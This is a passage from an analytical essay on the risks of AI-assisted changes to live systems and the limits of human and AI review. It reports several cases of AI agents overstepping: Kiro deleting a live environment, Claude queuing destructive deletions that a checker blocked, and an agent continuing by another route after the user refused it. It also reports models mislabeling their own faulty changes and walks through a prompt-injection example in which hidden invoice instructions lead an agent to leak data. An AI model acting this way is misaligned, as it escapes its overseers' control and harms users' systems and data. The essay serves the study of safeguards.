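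Neither side disputes that Amazon then introduced mandatory peer review for production access, meaning access to live systems. Amazon did not specify whether a colleague must approve each change or only the access. Reviewing access could catch a misconfigured role, but an agent with a correct role could still make a bad decision. Reviewing each deletion would give someone a chance to question why the agent was deleting a live environment. Amazon could also block such deletions automatically, which would not depend on a colleague noticing the danger.

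### Two bad days at the online shop

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's shop had four high-severity incidents in one week in March. Internal documents described in the press give details of two. On 2 March, the shop lost about 120,000 orders, and the documents named an AI assistant as a contributor. On 5 March, orders in North America fell by 99%, and the shop lost 6.3 million orders.

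The second outage lasted nearly six hours. Customers could not check out, see their past orders or rely on the prices shown. Insurance Journal (2026) reported a peak of about 22,000 complaints on the tracking website Downdetector, though such counts are a poor measure of an outage this size. Amazon publicly blamed "a software code deployment". According to the internal documents, a single authorised operator had made a configuration change outside the formal approval process.

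If the losses were spread evenly over the six hours, the shop lost about 17,500 orders a minute, and a repair within half an hour would have saved more than 90% of the lost orders. Some customers presumably came back later to buy, so the shop lost fewer sales than orders.

Responding to the press coverage, Amazon said that only one of the week's incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon did not date the incident, but it was probably the one on 2 March. The company said the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

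### How much did AI contribute?

| | Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Shop, 2 March 2026 | Shop, 5 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 13 hours without a cost-tracking tool | About 120,000 lost orders | 6.3 million lost orders |
| Authority | Engineers let the agent act alone, according to an employee | Unknown | One authorised operator, outside the approval process |
| Reported part of AI | Deleted the environment | Probably gave an engineer inaccurate advice | None |
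| Amazon's explanation | Misconfigured role | User error that spread too far | Software deployment |

The 5 March outage accounts for 98% of the lost orders in the two March incidents, and no public evidence links it to AI. It closely resembles older cases such as the S3 outage of 2017, when there was also no automatic limit to stop one authorised person's mistake. AWS added a limit after the S3 outage, but it could not protect a different part of Amazon from a different kind of change.

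AI had a clearer part in the smaller incident, because the engineer acted on the tool's advice and the advice was wrong. Amazon's claim that the cause was unrelated to AI therefore goes too far. An engineer could have found the same outdated page without AI and made the same mistake, but might also have noticed the page's date or asked its author. An assistant's answer can leave out the date and the author. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance. It could also have the assistant show the source and age of its information.

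The statement that no incident involved AI-written code does not rule out other ways AI tools could have contributed. Kiro reportedly deleted an environment in the December outage, and the assistant gave advice in March. Either can happen without faulty code, so a rule that covered only AI-written code could miss both.

Amazon's reply also covers only about a week. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note, written for a meeting on 10 March, that described a "trend of incidents" over recent months. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" and a "high blast radius", or wide reach, among the incidents' characteristics. Amazon could be right about that week even if AI tools had contributed to earlier incidents.

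The note is not strong evidence against AI either. Roytburg reports that it did not identify the incidents, and that the newspaper found someone had deleted a reference to AI before the meeting. That person may have been correcting an unsupported claim or removing an embarrassing one. Engineers also told the newspaper that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to handle each day. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages.

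Some later summaries make much stronger claims than this evidence supports. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes severe outages at both the shop and AWS to AI-assisted code. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* uses the six-hour outage to introduce the risks of deploying AI, though it also includes Amazon's denial. A researcher counting AI failures from such summaries could easily include the 6.3 million lost orders.

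### The disputed sign-off rule

The most widely repeated detail of the March meeting was a new approval rule. The Financial Times first reported that junior and mid-level engineers "will now require" a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change, attributing this to Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president who runs the shop's technology. Ars Technica's headline, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), presented the rule as fact.

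An apparently later version of the newspaper's article drops the words "will now", so the sentence could describe an existing practice. Amazon's published reply denies that the company introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, but an older requirement could still exist. However, the company also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need such a sign-off at all (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

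Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, or the newspaper may have misread a narrower instruction. The full note would probably settle this, but it is not public. Either way, the rule as reported would not have addressed the largest outage, on 5 March, because it applied to AI-assisted changes and the operator that day had bypassed the existing approval process. This does not show whether senior engineers could judge AI-assisted changes well.

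### Ninety days of extra checks

Amazon also began a 90-day "code safety reset". The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the reset covered roughly 335 "Tier-1" systems, which handle customer-facing functions such as ordering and payment. The company combined two-person review of changes with automated checks to add what internal documents called "controlled friction" while it worked on more lasting safeguards.

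This programme helps explain how the press could report stricter approval while Amazon denied a new rule for AI users. Amazon chose which systems to cover by their importance to customers, so an engineer would face the extra review with or without an AI tool. That is sensible, because a bad setting in the payment system does the same damage whether it came from an engineer or an AI tool.

Either part of the programme might have helped on 5 March. A second person might have questioned the change, but the operator had already bypassed one formal process, so the deployment tool would have had to enforce the review. Automated checks could have stopped the change without a reviewer if they tested for the right fault and the operator could not bypass them too.

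On 2 March, a colleague who knew the system might have recognised that the advice was out of date, but one who checked it with the same assistant would probably have got the same answer. CrowdStrike's validator had a similar problem, because it relied on the same wrong number as the rule writers.

Two-person review also takes a lot of time at this scale. Suppose each of the 335 systems received four changes a day and each review took 15 minutes. The reviews would take 335 hours a day, the full-time work of about 42 engineers. Amazon could reasonably spend that time for three months while it built automatic checks.

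Amazon does not appear to have published any results. If the programme began in the week of the meeting, it ended in early June. Even a sharp fall in outages over those months would be weak evidence that it worked, because Amazon introduced it after an unusually bad week. If the shop normally has one severe incident a week, it will usually have fewer in the week after it has four, whatever its managers do. A better test would compare the 335 systems with similar ones outside the programme, before and after it began.

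### Later trouble at Amazon

Two later reports show little about whether the reset worked. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, describes a failed coding project that used the AI model Claude and cost Amazon $1.8 million. Nobody noticed for nearly five months. This was a cost overrun, not an outage, but it points to the same need for an automatic limit. The project cost about $12,000 a day on average, so a $100,000 cap would have stopped it in just over a week.

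International Business Times' *Amazon Down On Black Friday?* (2026) reported a sharp rise in complaints from American shoppers about Amazon's website and app on Black Friday, 27 November 2026. It found no official confirmation of the problems and did not link them to AI.

Amazon has not retreated from AI since the outages. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) shares a memo telling engineers that AI will be at the centre of their work. The memo calls for judging engineers by long-term results and warns that rewarding people for using more AI or producing more code could raise costs and make systems needlessly complex.

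Making more changes is also a risk in itself. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told Rogelberg that AI tools help engineers produce more code faster, which can disrupt how a company checks and deploys it. Faster coding raises *n*, the number of changes per day in the earlier formula. If AI helped the hypothetical online shop's engineers make 400 changes a day instead of 200, a faulty one would get out every two and a half days instead of every five, even if AI-assisted changes were as safe as the others.

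## Can people meaningfully approve changes that AI proposes?

If AI lets engineers produce more changes, requiring a person to approve each one seems like a natural way to limit the pace, because AI-driven change can then go no faster than people work. In 2024, a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety applied this idea to AI development itself, calling for no AI system to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance" (recounted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*).

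Part of the argument is clearly right. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review had become a bottleneck. It cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slow parts of a process limit the speed of the whole. If a change takes four hours to write and one hour to review, AI that cuts the writing time to nothing makes the team five times as fast. Better AI can't speed the team up further while the review still takes an hour.

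### A limit on the number of changes

In the simple model of harm, this brake limits *n*, the number of changes a day. Suppose AI proposes 2,000 changes a day at the online shop, but its reviewers have time to check only 200 properly. They can keep to 200, or they can approve all 2,000 by spending a tenth of the time on each. The table shows the average number of servers hit per day if one change in a thousand is faulty and people take half an hour to respond.

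| Changes approved per day | Spread over 1 minute | Spread over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,000 | 42 |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | 417 |

Approving only 200 changes instead of 2,000 cuts the harm by a factor of ten, or more if reviewers hurrying through 2,000 would also miss a larger share of faults. But a limit on approvals doesn't restrict how far each approved change can spread, and 2,000 changes released slowly do about a fifth of the harm of 200 released in a minute.

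Requiring human approval does not limit how large each change can be. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-written changes at one software company were about 56% larger than others. A single approval can cover a much larger change than those.

### Reading a million lines

Bun is a popular program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of websites. In May 2026, its creator had Claude translate it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. In 11 days, they turned 535,496 lines of Zig into a change that added 1,009,272 lines. Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at its peak.

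Guides to code inspection commonly recommend reading no more than a few hundred lines an hour. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,500 hours, or 315 eight-hour days, to read the new code once. Someone who read ten times as fast would still need 32 working days, almost three times as long as the whole project. Keeping up with Claude at its peak would have taken 195 people reading at once. A proper check would take even longer, because the reader would also have to compare the Rust with the original Zig.

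Sumner read a lot of the code in both languages side by side, but he relied mainly on other checks. At least two further copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case, they caught new code that would free the same memory twice, which can crash a program. When a mistake kept recurring, Sumner changed the instructions that produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand. Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks, then had to pass on every type of computer Bun supports. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried the program himself and approved the change.

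The team knows of 19 things that the translation broke and has since fixed them all. Most of these faults came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one safety check also did necessary work, which was lost because Rust leaves that type of check out of the finished program. A person comparing the two versions line by line could easily have missed this, so reading all the code would not have guaranteed a better result.

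Sumner works for Anthropic. Translating a program is also an unusually favourable case, because the old program defined the correct behaviour and its tests worked unchanged on the new version. A new feature has no such reference, and the same model may write both the code and its tests, so both can contain the same misunderstanding.

Anthropic put the new code into Claude Code, its AI coding agent, in June. Willison (2026), a programmer who examined his own copy, concluded that the Rust version was running on millions of devices. Even a limit of one approval a day would have allowed this change.

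### Fifty requests later

AI agents also run commands and edit files, and many ask the user's permission before each step. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Engineers call this approval fatigue, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as a drawback of asking every time.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with the approval boards, the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when a request gives them something to evaluate.

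To test whether people would stop a clearly dangerous command, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed such a command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker, which uses an AI model to judge each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

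Anthropic was testing its own product, and it does not give the checker's false alarm rate in this experiment. The testers were not risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than engineers on a live system. But the stakes were the same throughout, so that would not explain why they did worse later in a session. Some of the decline could come from hasty testers, who get through 50 requests sooner than careful ones, but fatigue is the more natural explanation.

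Some users avoid approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effects. For instance, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" allows whatever instructions that file contains.

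### When the code outgrows the reviewers

The best evidence on AI-written code in a working company comes from He and colleagues, who followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of changes each completed. The number of changes roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

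| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares and the growth in changes start from about the same time, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Human review did slow work somewhat, since AI-written changes took about 20% longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to completion. But the company reached its target mostly by letting changes bypass human review. An approval rule limits the pace of change only if the operator enforces it when work piles up, which is when the pressure to relax it is greatest.

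The share of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weak evidence about rare disasters, because a change can cause an outage without being reversed, and a latent fault may not have been found yet. The study by He and colleagues covered only one company, which gave its engineers unlimited use of AI tools.

Reviewers of open-source AI projects are also commenting less per line of code. Bodkin and colleagues found that by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code had fallen to 36% of the overall rate in early 2024. For changes with no sign of AI use, the figure was 46%. Reviewers therefore seem to be spreading their attention over more code of every kind, though some of the unmarked changes probably involved AI too.

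Relying on AI may also weaken the skills that a reviewer needs. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who used AI ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults, and on average they saved little time.

Bodkin and colleagues conclude that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. They want independent auditors to pick pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If nobody can, any release that depends on the work would have to wait. This would give engineers a strong reason to keep up with what the AI writes, although nobody seems to have tried it at an AI company yet. "Meaningless" goes too far for changes to live systems, because an approver who doesn't understand the code can still insist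 that a change go to a small group of machines first and that there be a tested way to undo it.

### Approving plans and limits

A person could approve an agent's plan once, or set limits on what it may do, and then let it carry out the steps. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports this approach by comparing two imaginary safeguards, one that sends a reviewer five requests a day and another that sends 500. The second involves more oversight but may be less safe, since by the 300th harmless request the reviewer is ready to approve anything. The paper's results come from modelling rather than experiments with people, but they fit the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, likewise recommends that agents confirm a task's goal and scope before they start.

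A permission that someone sets in advance may not suit a later situation, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out. When Amazon's engineers gave Kiro its permissions, they presumably weren't thinking that it might delete a live environment. Agents can also do more than a task requires while staying within their permissions. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent carried on by another route.

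People also tend to set very loose limits. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A limit that the operator builds into the system, such as a maximum number of servers per command, is harder to weaken because an impatient user can't waive it.

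### Showing the approver the consequences

Some approval requests look harmless because the danger comes from earlier steps. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the total of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename is unremarkable, but sending the file would break the user's instructions.

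*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of approval request using cases like this. Eighty volunteers, in four groups of 20, each ruled on six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
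| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information more than halved the volunteers' approvals of unsafe requests. Most of the gain came from giving them more facts. Spelling out the consequence brought a further gain, but that could be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than in ordinary work, which may have kept the volunteers alert. Even with the short description, they refused 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate among Anthropic's testers.

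People also take twice as long to answer the fuller request as the short description. At 500 requests a day, decisions would take 4.6 hours instead of 2.3, so this method works best when there are few requests. Even with the fuller request, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe ones.

The summary also depends on software working out the consequence correctly. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what an agent does and ignores the agent's own account. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If it misses one, the approver sees a reassuring summary. Tracing a file through a dozen steps is easier than predicting the effects of a change like Cloudflare's to its database permissions in November 2025, which nobody had connected with its web servers.

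### AI reviewers and shared errors

AI models can review changes as fast as other models write them. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed. The best AI reviewer identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before the changes went in, and people and AI together caught 82.1%.

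That still leaves almost one known bug in five. The AI reviewers did up to 25.5% worse on a large company's private code, where more of the bugs depended on knowledge of the wider system. They also did worse on large changes and on bugs that weren't visible in the change itself. Human approvers have the same difficulty, so adding an AI reviewer may not help much with the faults behind the largest outages. Anthropic estimates that an AI review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. That would be a considerable improvement, but the rest would still have reached users.

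AI reviewers also raise false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that they often judge correct code as failing to meet its requirements, and that asking for more elaborate explanations can make this worse. Human reviewers may also focus on what the AI flags instead of deciding for themselves what to examine. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

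A second AI reviewer helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share *m* of faults, and *c* is the correlation between their misses, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide:

**Share missed by both = m² + c × m × (1 − m)**

In the earlier example of two checks that each miss 10%, a correlation of 0.36 raises the share that both miss from 1% to 4.2%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 only reduces that share to 3.3%.

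These correlations come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), in which 15 models judged whether statements were true. The correlation averaged 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. Choosing different families barely helped, because the models' individual accuracy mattered more. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false statements, compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs. Under another method of reading the models' judgements, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Judging short statements differs from reviewing code, but an operator shouldn't assume that a second model from another company provides an independent check.

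The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) report that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Better models also make fewer mistakes, so two reviewers may still miss fewer in total, but the mistakes they miss will be ones that no model detects.

Having a model check its own work is riskier. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models updating old code accidentally changed the code's behavior in 262 cases, then labeled 83 of those changes (31.7%) as faithful to the original. Five of the models missed almost none of their own mistakes, while five others missed between 20% and all of them. A model's error rate did not predict how well it spotted its own errors, so an operator has to test the particular model it plans to use.

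Tests and staged rollouts complement an AI reviewer better than a second opinion from a similar model does, because they show what the change does. A crash on a canary server will reveal a fault even if every model missed it.

### Saving people for irreversible steps

An operator could let an agent take reversible steps freely and require a person's approval only for irreversible ones. If one request in a hundred is irreversible, a person who would have reviewed 500 requests a day reviews five, and can spend several minutes on each. Anthropic now uses its automatic checker by default for most individual users, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

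Somebody has to decide in advance which steps are irreversible, which is hard because a change can be easy to reverse when its effects are not. CrowdStrike could withdraw its file, but technicians still had to visit the crashed computers. Knight could remove its new code but still owned the shares. Both changes would have looked reversible on an approval form. It would be better to ask whether the operator could undo the worst effects of the change, and how long that would take. Rogers would probably have misjudged this when it deleted its routing filter, because restoring a filter looks easy until the routers become unreachable.

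A series of reversible steps can also add up to something irreversible, as in the invoice example, where every step before the last stayed inside the company. And if the operator labels too many steps irreversible, the person approving them will soon face another stream of routine requests.

### AI agents in incident response

AI may also help people recover from bad changes. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of AI training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the affected computers and a short description of the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option, then reproduced them and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

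Diagnosis took most of the time in several of the earlier outages, including about 14 hours at Rogers, so faster diagnosis could be very valuable. How much it helps depends on how fast the change spreads. Suppose an agent cuts the online shop's response time from 30 minutes to three. A faulty setting that spreads over ten minutes would then affect 3,000 of the 10,000 servers instead of all of them. One that spreads in a minute would still affect them all, though for less time.

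Companies have begun to sell agents for this work. In Stevens (2026), *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, an executive of NeuBird AI says that one large technology company used to take a week to roll out a security patch, and that his firm's agent can do it in seconds, subject to the customer's approvals. The interview took place at an event where the publisher was a paid media partner, and he gave no figures on how often the agent gets a diagnosis wrong. His example is also worrying because a patch that reaches every machine within seconds, like CrowdStrike's file, spreads too fast for anyone, perhaps including the agent, to stop it.

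An agent can also act quickly on a wrong diagnosis. During one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 groups of running software and lined up deletions that would have destroyed training work on hundreds of processors. The automatic checker blocked the commands. People misdiagnose problems too. Knight's staff blamed the new code and removed it from seven healthy servers, and Cloudflare's engineers mistook a bad file for an attack. An agent given the same misleading evidence might well reach the same conclusion, but it could act everywhere before anyone had time to object.

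Finding the cause and applying the repair call for different permissions. An agent that only reads logs and suggests causes can do little direct harm, although a confident wrong answer may mislead the engineers. It could also have standing approval to pause a rollout, which usually does little harm if the diagnosis is wrong. A repair that alters live machines is a change like any other, and the agent can try it on a few of them first. If Knight's staff had first removed the new code from just one server, Power Peg would have started there and the other six would have kept working.
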